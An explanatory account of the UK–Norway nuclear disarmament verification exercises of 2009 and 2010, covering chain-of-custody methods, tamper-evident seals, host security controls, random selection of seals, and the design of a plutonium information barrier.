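Norway and the United Kingdom identified several moments when Torland could have diverted material or presented a fake. They doubted that a host would take the risk, since it could not have foreseen these opportunities and was unlikely to get them again. This is reasonable for opportunities that arise by chance, such as when an escort is distracted, but less convincing for those that a host creates during the negotiation. A Torland with a dummy bomb could also have refused the measurement outside the container, citing the same security concerns as an honest Torland, and the inspectors would have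 had to decide whether to believe it.

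## June 2009: following a mock bomb through dismantlement

The British team, again playing Luvania, returned to Norway in June 2009 to follow one Odin bomb through dismantlement at Torland's mock laboratory in Kjeller, near Oslo. The team had to confirm that the pit reached the monitored store, but could not be in the room when anyone opened the bomb. In a note published before the visit, DSA (2009) explained that inspectors in this position must rely largely on measurements taken outside the containers holding the weapon and its parts.

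### How the inspectors kept track of the pit

The work took several days. According to Høibråten, the sequence was temporary storage, mechanical dismantlement, dismantlement of the physics package, and monitored storage, with transport between sites.

Before the bomb entered a dismantlement area, the inspectors swept the empty rooms with hand-held radiation detectors. Heireng and Enger explain that a radioactive source hidden in the room could otherwise turn the information barrier's light green, whatever was in the container. The inspectors used one instrument for gamma rays and another for neutrons, because it is harder to block both kinds of radiation from a hidden source. Lead stops gamma rays but lets most neutrons through, while the plastics that slow neutrons do little to stop gamma rays.

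As soon as an area was clean, the inspectors put seals inside it so that they would notice if anybody took material out by an unofficial route. The two sides kept as few entrances as the work allowed. From then on, the inspectors checked every person, tool and container that crossed the boundary in either direction, except the sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the bomb or its pit, for which they relied on the information barrier. A 1997 study by the US Department of Energy (DOE) had listed this way of monitoring an area as *portal perimeter continuous monitoring*. Cliff and colleagues found it particularly useful in June 2009 for the steps that the inspectors could not watch.

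Torland's staff then worked behind closed doors. Photographs published by NORSAR show some of what the inspectors did not see, including staff removing the Odin from its transport container and the pit inside the bomb after they had taken off a hatch. At the end of each stage, Torland presented the pit in a different sealed container, and the information barrier confirmed that the declared material was inside. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors, and a container could leave only after they had found nothing radioactive in it.

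At the end of each day the pit went into an interim store, which the inspectors had secured against tampering. After the last stage they swept the rooms again, in case anything had been left behind. The pit then went to a nuclear waste storage facility, which represented Torland's monitored store.

The method lets inspectors locate the pit without seeing any weapon part. If the room was empty at the start, everything crossing the boundary was checked, and only one container holds radioactive material, then the pit must be in that container.

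The 2009 prototypes could not check the mass of the material. If Torland had cut a piece off the pit, the light would probably have stayed green, and only the sweeps and seals could have revealed the loss.

Inspectors under the US–Russian New START treaty could make only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The Luvanian team's sweeps of the empty containers served the same purpose, but the team also tried to confirm what was in the full container, which is a much more sensitive request to make of a host.

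### How the hosts controlled the inspectors

Each morning the two teams met in the inspector station, in the low-security part of the site, to go through the day's work. Torland had asked for a short CV of every inspector so that it could simulate background checks. Each time an inspector entered the high-security area, Torland's staff compared these details with proof of identity, collected the inspector's phone and watch, and searched the inspector with a metal detector. The inspectors also pretended to change into clothes supplied by Torland.

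The change of clothes was meant to prevent inspectors from secretly collecting material, as well as to reveal hidden recorders. After Field Test 34, the American trial of 1967, its organisers had warned that inspectors could collect tiny samples without their escorts noticing. Cliff and colleagues report that the Luvanian inspectors could not even bring in paper tissues, although several had severe colds.

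Inside the high-security area, guards and escorts kept the inspectors to the agreed rooms and activities. Torland covered sensitive objects and marked off the zones that the inspectors could not enter. It supplied all the equipment used there, including pens and numbered notepads. The two sides held the measurement data jointly until Torland cleared it for use in the inspector station, where the inspectors could use their own computers.

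These controls caused arguments, some heated. Torland's rule was to grant access unless it could find a security or proliferation reason to refuse. Its head of security often opposed this bitterly and wanted the British to justify each request instead. Some Norwegians accused the British of asking for more access merely to "probe the limits of the envelope". Cliff and colleagues conclude that a host has to explain its refusals, because an inspector will judge a draped object by the explanation given for it. This is good advice when the explanation is not itself sensitive.

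Draping also left a gap in the accounting for material, because the inspectors could not seal draped tools that Torland's staff needed for the dismantlement. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that such an object could hide a shielded source or a shielded container for removing material. They said the problem needed more thought but proposed no solution.

One possible remedy is a purpose-built dismantlement plant. Heireng and Enger suggest that the inspecting party could follow its construction and satisfy itself that there were no hidden rooms or doors. A new building would also have no contamination from earlier weapons work, which inspectors might otherwise detect in their sweeps. Cliff and colleagues also favour the idea, but warn that the cost could easily rise out of control.

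### Glitter, photographs and peeling paint

The seals identified the containers, showed whether anybody had opened them, and secured the rooms. Torland supplied the seals, which were commercial products. A host with identical spares could break a seal, tamper with what was inside, and put on another.

The inspectors therefore marked each seal themselves with ordinary glitter in an adhesive, which they added in the inspector station shortly before using the seal. The flakes settled at random, so a forger would have had to reproduce the position of every one. The inspectors photographed the pattern when they applied the seal and again when they returned to check it.

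The inspectors then used a *blink comparison*, in which two pictures alternate quickly on the same spot of a screen. Flakes that have not moved seem to stand still, and any difference between the pictures appears to jump. Norway and the United Kingdom found this very effective, but people disagreed about relying on a human eye to judge the result. The two countries thought software might do this instead. The inspectors ran the comparison on their own software, but Torland, the host, had supplied the equipment used in the secure area. If that included the camera, the result also depended on Torland not having altered the pictures.

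The seals were harder to attach than to check. Some began to peel off the painted walls, and the glitter on seals in awkward places was difficult to photograph. The team needed so many seals that applying and checking them took a great deal of time, and it never sealed the vehicles to its own satisfaction. Høibråten told fellow specialists in 2011 that certain types of seal were "not fit for purpose".

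Norway and the United Kingdom thought the seals might be adequate for short periods, but over longer ones a host with a state's resources could find and exploit any weakness. Cliff and colleagues suggest research on *tamper-indicating enclosures*, such as a box around a piece of equipment or an outer pack around a container, which would reduce the number of points to seal. Inspectors could also watch a site continuously, as participants did in the later exercise at Sandia that DSA describes.

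The inspectors once found that somebody had disturbed their seals. A facility employee, whom nobody had told about the exercise, had pulled on a door. The inspectors learned this from imaginary camera footage, so somebody running the exercise must have told them what it would have shown. Cliff and colleagues take the episode as evidence that cameras make a useful second line of defence. The seals worked, but the episode did not test whether a real camera would have covered that door or whether a real host would have released the footage. Torland had agreed to cameras only where they would show nothing sensitive, such as ceilings and exits that were out of use.

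The inspectors also criticized their own work. They felt they had rushed in when they should first have considered how a host might try to cheat in each area and which measures would stop it.

These practical findings are the most solid result of the visit. One trial is enough to show that a seal can come off a painted wall, whether or not the host was honest or the plutonium was real.

### Who took the measurements?

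The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would do all the measuring and sealing while the inspectors supervised. Norway and the United Kingdom report that they occasionally departed from this plan. The hosts had too few people to both guard the visitors and help them with their work, and some facility staff were confused about which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

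Cliff and colleagues, who wrote as VERTIC's observers, also mention that inspectors were alone with the containers. They add that, because of misunderstandings, Torland let the inspectors take "all measurements themselves" and so lost control over a major aspect of the process.

"All" is probably too strong. One of NORSAR's photographs shows a host representative operating the information barrier on the bomb's transport container while an inspector watches, as the plan required. Torland's staff may have operated the barrier at least some of the time while the inspectors did the routine sweeps. That would make both accounts roughly right, but neither gives this explanation.

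The two accounts imply different remedies. If Torland was short of people, it needed more escorts or a better division of labour. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest assigning staff to particular areas, objects or pieces of equipment, so that each escort has to master only part of the agreement. In a plant that limits how many people may be in a room, extra escorts would leave space for fewer inspectors and slow their work. If the problem was a misunderstanding, extra staff would have helped only if they knew what the plan said. Cliff and colleagues think that hosts should rehearse before the visitors arrive.

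In a real weapons plant, either version would be a serious failure. The detectors used for sweeping show only the amount of radiation, so an unsupervised reading would reveal far less than a full spectrum. But a host that has lost track of who is measuring what cannot be sure that no sensitive information has leaked. Torland nevertheless said afterwards it was satisfied that the visit had not compromised its national security and that it had met its non-proliferation obligations throughout.

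### What "high confidence" rested on

In their final report, Luvania's inspectors wrote that they had used every technique they thought necessary for an unbroken chain of custody. They had used the information barrier four times, and each time it had confirmed the presence of the cobalt that stood in for plutonium. They described Torland's cooperation as "exemplary". They concluded that they could therefore confirm "with a high degree of confidence" that the objects declared as the Odin and its containers had gone through the declared process.

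Torland's helpfulness is weak evidence, since a host that had swapped the pit would have had just as much reason to be helpful. Relations between the teams also grew friendlier during the week. Norway and the United Kingdom note that this happens in real inspections and can help to build trust, but that inspectors need to keep a professional distance. Cliff and colleagues think that the hosts' openness contributed to Luvania's verdict of high confidence. They themselves concluded that the team could have only "some confidence" that Torland had dismantled a warhead and disposed of its material. The two assessments are partly about different things, because Luvania vouched for the movement of declared objects and did not claim that one of them was a warhead.

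The four green lights are better evidence, though limited. Engineers had tested both prototypes beforehand, and both worked in the field. But all four readings were of containers that held the cobalt source, so the visit did not show whether the light would have turned red for a wrong item.

The inspectors also had to trust equipment supplied by the host. The players treated it as checked and approved before the exercise began, but nobody had authenticated it. This was a large omission, because altering the instruments is an old way to cheat. According to Anderson and colleagues, the organisers of Field Test 34 practised evasion in 80 of the operations in which inspectors measured plutonium or uranium, and the inspectors caught at most three cases. *Differential fuzz testing* still describes authentication as an open problem in arms control.

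Cliff and colleagues point out that even a four per cent detection rate could deter a host that has to cheat often. If each attempt carries an independent four per cent risk, the chance of being caught at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent, but a host that needs only one swap faces a four per cent risk. The June 2009 exercise did not produce a detection rate because nobody cheated.

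The teams also had no scale for measuring their confidence. The inspectors chose the word "high" themselves after a single inspection, and another team might have chosen a different word after seeing the same things. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that both teams were highly confident they had met their obligations "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. They concluded that any international discussion of confidence would ideally need some way to measure it. They believed that inspectors should be able to maintain a chain of custody with a high degree of confidence once the technology was good enough.

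### Why nobody could confirm that it was an Odin

None of the measures used in June 2009 could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. This is an example of the initialization problem. If Torland had put a lump of plutonium in an old bomb casing and kept the real weapon elsewhere, the seals would still have held, all four lights would still have been green, and Luvania could have written the same report.

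The planners knew in advance that the approach did not address initialization. Reistad and colleagues had told NPT members so in May 2009, and the two governments later wrote that the exercises were never meant to solve that problem. Cliff and colleagues, however, present the information barrier as an attempt to solve it. The barrier was the closest thing the inspectors had to a test of the bomb itself.

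In its 2000 study, AWE had split the question into two tasks. *Provenance* means a chain of custody from the stockpile to the dismantlement plant, while *authentication* means checking the warhead that the host presents. The Luvanian inspectors' chain of custody began only when the bomb entered the dismantlement facility, and several of them said this was too late to confirm what the object was.

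The inspectors tried to fill the gap with documents. Torland gave them measurements and serial numbers that they could check against the casing, along with a short, censored history of the bomb with dates and signatures. But Torland had supplied both the papers and the bomb, so a matching serial number showed only that the two were consistent, and a host preparing a fake would make sure of that. Censorship may also remove details that inspectors could check against other evidence. The inspectors soon said that they needed measurements to back up the papers. Norway and the United Kingdom agreed that documents have limited value unless inspectors can link them to measurements and other evidence.

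Norway and the United Kingdom planned to improve their device by adding the Trilateral Initiative's other two tests, of isotopic ratio and mass. Even then, they expected that a device of this kind would only ever show that an object was *consistent* with being a nuclear weapon.

Only its design distinguishes a bomb from a lump of the same material, and the inspectors are not allowed to see the design. A test that uses the design needs a standard to compare the object with, and inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state may not know enough to judge whether that standard describes a real warhead. An information barrier can hide the measurements from them, but it cannot show that the host chose a genuine standard.

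Comparing the object with a template, a stored reading from a known example, avoids the need to describe the design. Anderson and colleagues summarise a proposal from the 1997 DOE study. The host would assemble several weapons that it declared to be of one type, and the inspectors would pick a few. A computer would check that their radiation signatures were alike, without showing them to anyone, and store the average under two locks, one for each side. The comparison shows only that the objects resemble one another. A host could therefore defeat it with a whole set of matching fakes, as Torland could in principle have done by building ten identical dummies, but that would be expensive.

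Somebody therefore has to obtain one weapon that is almost certainly real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes that inspectors arrive unannounced and take a warhead at random from a missile on duty. A state relies on such missiles to deter attack, so it is unlikely to have put dummies on them. This argument is persuasive for a missile force but would have helped Luvania less. The Odin was a gravity bomb, so it was not kept on a missile ready for launch, and Torland had already declared that it was giving up all ten. Inspectors would have had to reach the bombs while they were still in service. Cliff and colleagues similarly recommend that custody start as early as the deployment or storage site, ideally with inspectors watching staff separate the warhead from its delivery vehicle.

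Better measurement has not removed this dependence on circumstances. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine weapon, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a hoax. The device compares an object with a reference that the parties already accept as real. Confidence in that reference still comes from the circumstances in which inspectors obtained it, for example by taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon.

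The equipment used in June 2009 could not check the quality or quantity of weapons-grade material, so it could not meet even Heireng and Enger's easier goal of counting the material that the host gives up.

Norway and the United Kingdom were confident about a non-nuclear-weapon state's part in the chain of custody because seals, sweeps and door checks require no knowledge of how a bomb works. They called its part in initialization "unclear" because there was not yet a procedure in which anyone could be given a part.

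*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) argues that a complete method for establishing the first genuine template will require classified knowledge of how a country keeps custody of its stockpile. If so, a state such as Norway could help compare warheads with the template afterwards, but it might have to take a nuclear-weapon state's word that the original was real, unless the host shared some of its military secrets. The host's decision would be partly political, since details of how it stores and moves its weapons would not necessarily help anyone build one.

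## December 2010: an inspection with an uncooperative host

In December 2010, the UK and Norway held their third exercise, on an AWE site in Britain. The UK now played Torland and Norway played Luvania, so each country had the role it would have in a real inspection. One of the subjects Torland refused to discuss was how a state stores and moves its weapons.

### Why the planners wanted a harder host

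After the earlier exercises, the planners worried that security and non-proliferation concerns affected every part of an inspection, and that safety rules could restrict inspectors more than expected. The lightly secured Norwegian buildings had been a poor place to study either problem. Norway and the United Kingdom also felt that the safety rules there fell short of those in a real weapons complex.

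Taking Norwegians into a working warhead plant would have raised the proliferation risks that the partners had so far avoided, so they chose a low-security building on an AWE site, in an area unconnected with dismantlement. AWE's security and facility staff fitted it out with checkpoints and controls like those a weapons plant might have, which made the procedures realistic even though they protected no secrets.

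The players used the same documents as in 2008 and 2009, but the planners warned them that events would go differently. The planners now described Torland as a host that put security first, had little experience of inspections, and reacted to requests instead of offering help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the hosts were to follow the agreed inspection procedure only where it did not conflict with safety, security or non-proliferation.

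The planners knew this would produce more confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. They would count the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection.

Experts from AWE and the Ministry of Defence played the hosts. The Norwegian inspectors had experience from inspecting for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, from national nuclear safeguards, or from playing the hosts in the earlier exercises. They were to make a familiarisation visit to a single building, the storage/receipt facility, where a bomb would enter the dismantlement process. They had to learn how the building fitted into that process, get to know the containers, try out seals, and think about how to monitor a later dismantlement.

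### Day one: the refusals

The first day was for negotiation. Luvania's team arrived with draft procedures, a health and safety plan and an outline of its inspection report. It expected a full briefing, access to every relevant area, and building plans it could check for routes Torland might use to divert material.

Torland refused to release maps or plans because it considered the layout of the buildings part of their physical security. The inspectors wanted to confirm the site's location with GPS, but Torland allowed nobody, including its own staff, to take GPS readings there. It would not describe the transport vehicles or their timetable, or let the inspectors watch any transport. It also kept the construction of the bomb's container secret, on the grounds that the container helped protect the weapon.

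Most of these refusals concerned site security rather than bomb design. Heireng and Enger consider secrets of this kind negotiable.

Luvania also wanted to plan its radiation measurements, which it hoped to make as early as possible in the dismantlement. It asked to see and count all ten Odin bombs, take background radiation readings in the building, and measure the space where the detector would stand. Torland worried that background readings might reveal something about its operations, and suggested leaving the matter to later technical talks. But without these readings, the inspectors could not check the room for hidden radiation sources as they had in June 2009.

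The two sides then found that they understood the building's purpose differently. Torland explained that it had set the building aside for inspections and did not use it as a long-term store. It would bring a bomb there in its container when an inspection began, but would not reveal the long-term store's location or construction. Luvania's inspectors would therefore first encounter the bomb in a room chosen by the host, and would have no independent knowledge of where it had been. This made the initialization problem even harder.

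### Day two: four inspectors, 75 minutes

Torland allowed at most four inspectors into the building at once, for up to 75 minutes, and offered two visits so that the whole team could see it. It cited explosives and radiation safety as reasons for the limits. It also had a security motive, since small groups on short visits are easier to control.

To reach the building, the inspectors went through identity checks and searches, gave up their phones and cameras, and passed a second set of checks with detection equipment. They then changed into protective clothing at a *change barrier*. Inside, they had to stay on marked walkways and could not approach the walls. Only one inspector could go up to the container, to check the seals. Afterwards, Torland's security staff read the inspectors' notes and gave the inspectors photocopies of the cleared pages.

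The amount of security surprised the inspectors, because the hosts had mentioned some of these measures the day before but had not described them in detail. The time limit was the worst surprise. The inspectors expected 75 minutes in the room that held the container, because they took "facility" to mean that room. The hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed clothes.

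The changing took up a significant part of each visit. Two 75-minute visits by four people come to ten hours of inspectors' time. If changing in and out took 30 minutes (an invented figure), each group would have 45 minutes in the room, and the total would fall to six hours.

The inspectors found the safety rules more intrusive than they had expected. Because of the limit on numbers, they needed two visits to see one room, and their team was spread over several buildings and had trouble coordinating. The protective clothing also restricted them. The second group to visit a room can correct what the first missed only if the first has told it what to look for. British and American teams had faced the same difficulty in a 2008 exercise at AWE's Burghfield plant, where, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), they learned that monitors on different shifts must exchange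 information carefully.

Real warhead plants have similar limits. The National Nuclear Security Administration lists caps on the number of monitors, escorts and technicians among the obstacles there, and describes the plants' safety procedures as "not amenable to change". Høibråten had already concluded from the 2009 visit that safety rules often limited the inspectors most, and that hosts should give inspectors a full briefing well in advance.

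An inspector can't tell from outside whether a safety limit is real or just convenient for the host. Asking whether the host's own staff work under the same limit is a partial check. Torland could have passed that check on GPS readings, but to pass it on the number of people in the room, it would have had to show the inspectors the regulation or its own working practice.

### Choosing the seals at random

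Torland insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, so that Luvania could not take secret measurements. This complicated Luvania's plan to try out seals on the container, because a host can tamper with a seal before handing it over, for example by adding an adhesive that lets someone peel it off and put it back. The two sides agreed to try *random selection*, in which the inspectors choose which items to test and which to use, and the host cannot know the choice beforehand.

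Torland presented a batch of seals of a type both sides had approved. None had been in the high-security area, so there was little risk in letting some leave the site. Luvania picked two sets at random. It took the first set away for destructive testing, which can reveal hidden changes. The second set went into a clear plastic bag under *dual custody*, meaning Torland's staff held the bag while the inspectors kept it in sight. In the building, Torland's staff put these seals on the container and photographed them, and an inspector checked that they were secure.

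An invented example shows roughly how much protection this offers. Suppose Torland presents 20 seals, of which it has doctored 4, and Luvania tests 5. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 possible samples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(16,5) = 4,368 of them contain only good seals. The chance of catching at least one doctored seal is therefore 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 72 per cent.

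Torland also needs a doctored seal to end up on the container. If Luvania draws another 5 seals for use, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the test finds nothing and at least one of the seals drawn for use is doctored. In another 4 per cent of cases, the test also finds nothing, but all four doctored seals stay in the unused part of the batch. Doctoring fewer seals does not improve Torland's position much. A single doctored seal has a one-in-four chance of being tested and the same chance of being used.

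These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every doctored seal and the seals on the container are the ones Luvania chose. In December 2010 the inspectors could not be sure that the seals were the same ones. Norway and the United Kingdom report that both sides lost sight of them at points between when they were selected and when they were used in the building. A host that swapped the seals during such a gap would not need to doctor any in the original batch, so testing seals from that batch would reveal nothing. The hosts also could not be certain that nobody had interfered with an item entering their secure area.

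The glitter that the inspectors had used in June 2009 would have helped. If they had marked the second set of seals with it and photographed the set before it went into the bag, they could have checked later whether the same seals were on the container. They would still have needed a photograph they could trust, and in 2010 the hosts took the reference photographs.

Both sides thought random selection had given them some confidence in the seals, though the players called the sealing procedure "awkward". Nobody had designed the equipment or the escorting for it, and the escorts struggled to manage it even with extra staff. Norway and the United Kingdom were also dissatisfied with how equipment going in and data coming out were handled.

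The same idea could apply to more complicated devices. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, a paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues from the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, addresses the problem that Luvania faced: how to trust measurements from instruments that the host controls. A host could build several identical detectors and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. They would have to choose before any of the detectors had measured a warhead, because the host could not safely release one that might have stored secret data. Detectors cost far more than seals, so inspectors could probably test only a few, which would lower their chance of catching a doctored one.

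### Objectives met, with low confidence

The players and planners spent most of the third day out of role, reviewing the visit. They discussed it further in January 2011. In their 2012 report, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the inspectors had met the visit's objectives, but with low confidence in what they had learned.

That is a generous reading of the objectives. The inspectors entered the building, saw the container and tried the seals. They were also there to understand the processes and routes around the building, but they left without knowing how its work connected to the rest of the dismantlement and could not identify possible diversion routes. They knew too little about the container and the room to judge how easily Torland might defeat a seal or fool a radiation detector. Norway and the United Kingdom were blunter in their 2015 working paper, acknowledging that the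 inspectors had an incomplete overview of the building and had not developed a suitable inspection strategy.

Høibråten nevertheless reported in 2011 that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility, given "rigorous and elaborate procedures". The exercise only partly supports this. It showed that inspectors could get through the security and still see a container, but the hosts had no real secrets to lose if a measure failed.

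### How much did the host's attitude matter?

Confidence was low in December 2010, after being high in the earlier exercises. Norway and the United Kingdom took this as evidence for the advantages of a proactive, cooperative host, but the host's attitude was only one of several things that had changed since June 2009.

| | June 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the host | Treat the process as collaborative | Put security first and react to requests |
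| Host team | Norwegian | British, from AWE and the Ministry of Defence |
| Inspectors | British | Norwegian |
| Site | Norwegian buildings with light security | AWE building with simulated high security |
| Purpose | Follow a bomb through dismantlement | Get to know one building |
| Time | Several days | One day of talks and one on site |
| Safety rules | Less strict than in a weapons complex | Four inspectors for 75 minutes at a time |

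Any of these changes could have lowered confidence. The British inspectors in 2009 came from a country that builds warheads, whereas the Norwegian inspectors in 2010 remarked on how hard it was for a non-nuclear-weapon state to inspect such an unfamiliar place. The British also had four information-barrier readings and several days of seals and sweeps to support their verdict. The December 2008 visit would be a fairer comparison, because it too was a familiarisation visit, but the site, teams and safety rules also differed. With one exercise on each side of the comparison and no agreed scale of confidence, nobody can calculate how much of the fall in confidence came from the host's attitude.

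Only some of the trouble seems to have come from the host's lack of cooperation. Safety rules required the cap on numbers, so a friendly host would have had to enforce it too, and might also have refused to release the plans or the design of the container. But Torland could have warned the inspectors about the change of clothes, and explained what it meant by "facility", without revealing anything sensitive. The inspectors lost time and were caught off guard because the hosts did not volunteer this information, so that part of the trouble can fairly be blamed on their only reacting. Norway and the United Kingdom added that security and safety would still affect an inspection significantly with a cooperative host.

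British and American experience also suggests that the host's manner matters. When American visitors toured Burghfield in 2002, the plant let selected staff answer questions within limits. The visitors asked searching questions, and the staff gave away nothing sensitive. Pantex, the American dismantlement plant, gave its British visitors scripted answers in 2006. The visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real plant staff, and their confidence grew only as the hosts gave them more information. The plants and visitors were different, so these visits do not isolate the effect of the host's manner either, but the doubts at Pantex did arise from the way the hosts answered.

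A host can also damage trust by being too involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a Los Alamos study of the British–American exercise that ended in 2011. The hosts expected an equal part in checking the equipment, because a badly handled check could lead the monitors to reject a genuine dismantlement. The monitors did not expect to have to justify their decisions, and found the hosts' requests intrusive and controlling. When the monitors rebuffed them, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors wanted to cooperate.

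Those hosts were active, yet confidence still suffered. In both exercises the two sides had different expectations about who could do what. Mismatched expectations therefore explain the problems common to both exercises better than unhelpfulness alone, although an unhelpful host makes a mismatch harder to discover. Separating the two effects would require repeated trials in which only the host's behaviour changed. The later student experiments on trust were closer to this approach.

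Inspectors can also be highly confident and wrong. Luvania's inspectors had less information in 2010 than in 2009, so they had good reason to be less confident, whatever they thought of their hosts. A host's cooperation helps an inspector mainly if it provides more evidence.

### What to settle before the inspectors arrive

The most practical lesson was to define terms. Torland and Luvania argued about a building's purpose and where it began, though both teams worked in English from the same documents. At the UK-Norway Initiative's workshop a year later, delegates noted that people who share a language can still understand a word differently, and suggested compiling a glossary for warhead dismantlement. Definitions matter most when a host cannot discuss the details, because inspectors then have little besides the wording to rely on.

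The inspectors did not know the changing area existed, so even with a glossary they would not have known to ask about it. They needed to see the building, or at least discuss its operations at length beforehand, which is one reason to hold several familiarisation visits. Repeated visits would also let inspectors use what they learned on the first visit during the second, which they could not do in a single day.

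The purpose of these visits would be to write procedures so that both sides know what to expect and who has which rights and duties at each step. A host can draft general plans for managed access on its own, but Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that it can finish them only with its treaty partner. The plans would have to cover people and also equipment, from its delivery to its removal. Such coverage might have prevented the gap in custody over the seals. Many plans would also change how a plant normally works, so the host's domestic regulators would have to approve them, and approval could take a long time. Improvising avoids that delay, but a cautious host that improvises will tend to restrict more than it needs to.

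Norway and the United Kingdom also suggested that hosts examine why each piece of information is secret. A state might share some details of a building's physical protection with its treaty partner, provided the partner kept them from the public, and change its guarding arrangements to compensate. Luvania could then have received the plans it wanted without learning anything about the Odin's design. Norway and the United Kingdom imagined both treaty partners sharing such information, but Luvania had no weapons plant and would have had little to offer.

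## The jointly designed information barrier, from a cobalt source to plutonium

British and Norwegian engineers began developing the information barrier in 2007. Luvania's inspectors would have used it for the radiation measurement that they could not plan in December 2010. According to Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, the project aimed to understand how to build and maintain joint confidence in verification equipment.

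Norway and the United Kingdom stressed in 2015 that their information barrier was a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in the field. How far both sides could trust the joint design therefore matters as much as how well the device measures plutonium.

### From gamma rays to a coloured light

The system consists of a germanium detector and an electronic unit. When a gamma ray deposits its energy in the germanium crystal, it frees a proportional amount of electric charge, and the detector sends out a pulse of matching size. The electronic unit records the energy of each pulse. After many pulses, the counts at each energy form a spectrum, with peaks at the energies that the isotopes in the container emit strongly.

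Cheaper detectors made of sodium iodide also produce a spectrum, but their peaks are broad and neighbouring ones overlap. Germanium detectors separate them, which matters for plutonium because some of the useful gamma rays from plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 are close together in energy. However, a germanium detector works only when it is very cold.

The unit's software then checks the recorded energies against criteria both sides agreed in advance. In the 2009 prototypes, as Norway and the United Kingdom described them, a green light meant the declared type of radioactive material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit released no other information and deleted all the data as soon as it had displayed the result.

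"Not enough" here refers to the radiation reaching the detector, because the device did not weigh anything. A small source close by can produce the same count as a larger one behind a thick container wall.

With cobalt-60, the software only had to find two strong, well-separated peaks. With plutonium, it has to work out a ratio between two isotopes. The usual calculation starts from the number of counts, C, in a peak:

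C = N × λ × b × ε

N is the number of atoms of the isotope, λ is the rate at which they decay, b is the fraction of decays that produce this particular gamma ray, and ε is the fraction of those gamma rays that escape from the object and register in the detector. Physicists can look up λ and b. Dividing the equation for plutonium-240 by the one for plutonium-239 gives the ratio:

N₂₄₀ / N₂₃₉ = (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) × (λ₂₃₉ b₂₃₉ ε₂₃₉) / (λ₂₄₀ b₂₄₀ ε₂₄₀)

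If the two peaks are close in energy, the container wall absorbs both kinds of gamma ray almost equally, and the two ε terms nearly cancel. An inspector can therefore get a ratio without knowing how thick the wall is. This does not work for the total amount of plutonium, because calculating N for a single isotope still requires its ε.

Finally, the unit compares the ratio with an agreed limit and shows only whether the item passes. Norway and the United Kingdom chose a limit because a host may regard the exact composition of its weapon plutonium as sensitive. They expressed the limit as a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is equivalent to a maximum ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.

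Published compositions suggest that such a limit can be fairly loose. Padilla, Komkov and colleagues (2023), in *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, use a standard description of weapons-grade plutonium with about 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.06. One kind of plutonium from power reactors has 59 per cent plutonium-239 and 24 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.41. The Trilateral Initiative's limit of 0.10 lies between the two, much closer to the weapons-grade figure.

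### Why both sides have to trust the box

During a measurement, the unit holds the whole spectrum, which the host wants to keep secret, so the host has to worry that a malfunction or a hidden recorder could reveal it. The inspector sees only the light and has to rule out a device wired to show green whatever it measures.

Deleting the data protects the host, but it also prevents both sides from explaining a wrong result. If the light turns red for a genuine item, nobody can check the spectrum to find out whether the software misread a peak or another source in the building interfered. The two sides can only repeat the measurement or dispute the result, so an honest host has as much to lose as the inspector.

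The UK and Norway could have reduced the amount of secret data inside the box. Padilla and colleagues point out that designers can place a barrier early or late in the chain from detector to display. Removing sensitive information earlier leaves fewer ways for it to leak, but limits how thorough the analysis can be and how much an inspector can rely on the answer. The UK–Norway device has a late barrier, since its software works on the full set of recorded energies.

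Padilla and colleagues tried an early method that scores each gamma ray as it arrives, keeps only a few running totals, and never assembles a spectrum. On simulated data it separated weapons-grade material from a wide range of medical, industrial and other nuclear sources with 83 per cent accuracy. That is respectable for a method that keeps so little data, but an error rate of about one in six would be hard to accept in a treaty.

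The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2010 that inspection equipment should be restricted to agreed tasks and "incapable of acquiring sensitive information". The UK–Norway barrier cannot meet that requirement literally, because it has to acquire the spectrum before it can analyse it. The ministry presumably meant that the whole system, including the procedures around it, should guarantee that nothing sensitive leaves the box. But the wording shows how much a host would like the equipment never to acquire sensitive information at all, which a barrier that acts after the measurement cannot guarantee.

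American designers had already had trouble with authentication, the inspector's check that a device is genuine. Karpius and Williams (1999) complained that most earlier systems had treated it as an afterthought and had then met serious practical difficulties. They proposed giving it the same weight as protecting the host's secrets, and looking for the minimum hardware needed.

The UK and Norway started from the same position, but Norway, a state without nuclear weapons, helped design the information barrier. Norway's reviewers had argued for joint design in 2007, and by 2010 both governments called it essential. The engineers also tried to make it easier to check that an individual unit matched the design.

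### Standard parts and swappable modules

The electronic unit is light, runs on batteries and costs relatively little. Its designers used standard electronic components, so either country could buy the same parts from a supplier of its choice and compare them with those in the unit. They also laid the unit out so that an inspector could easily look for unauthorised changes.

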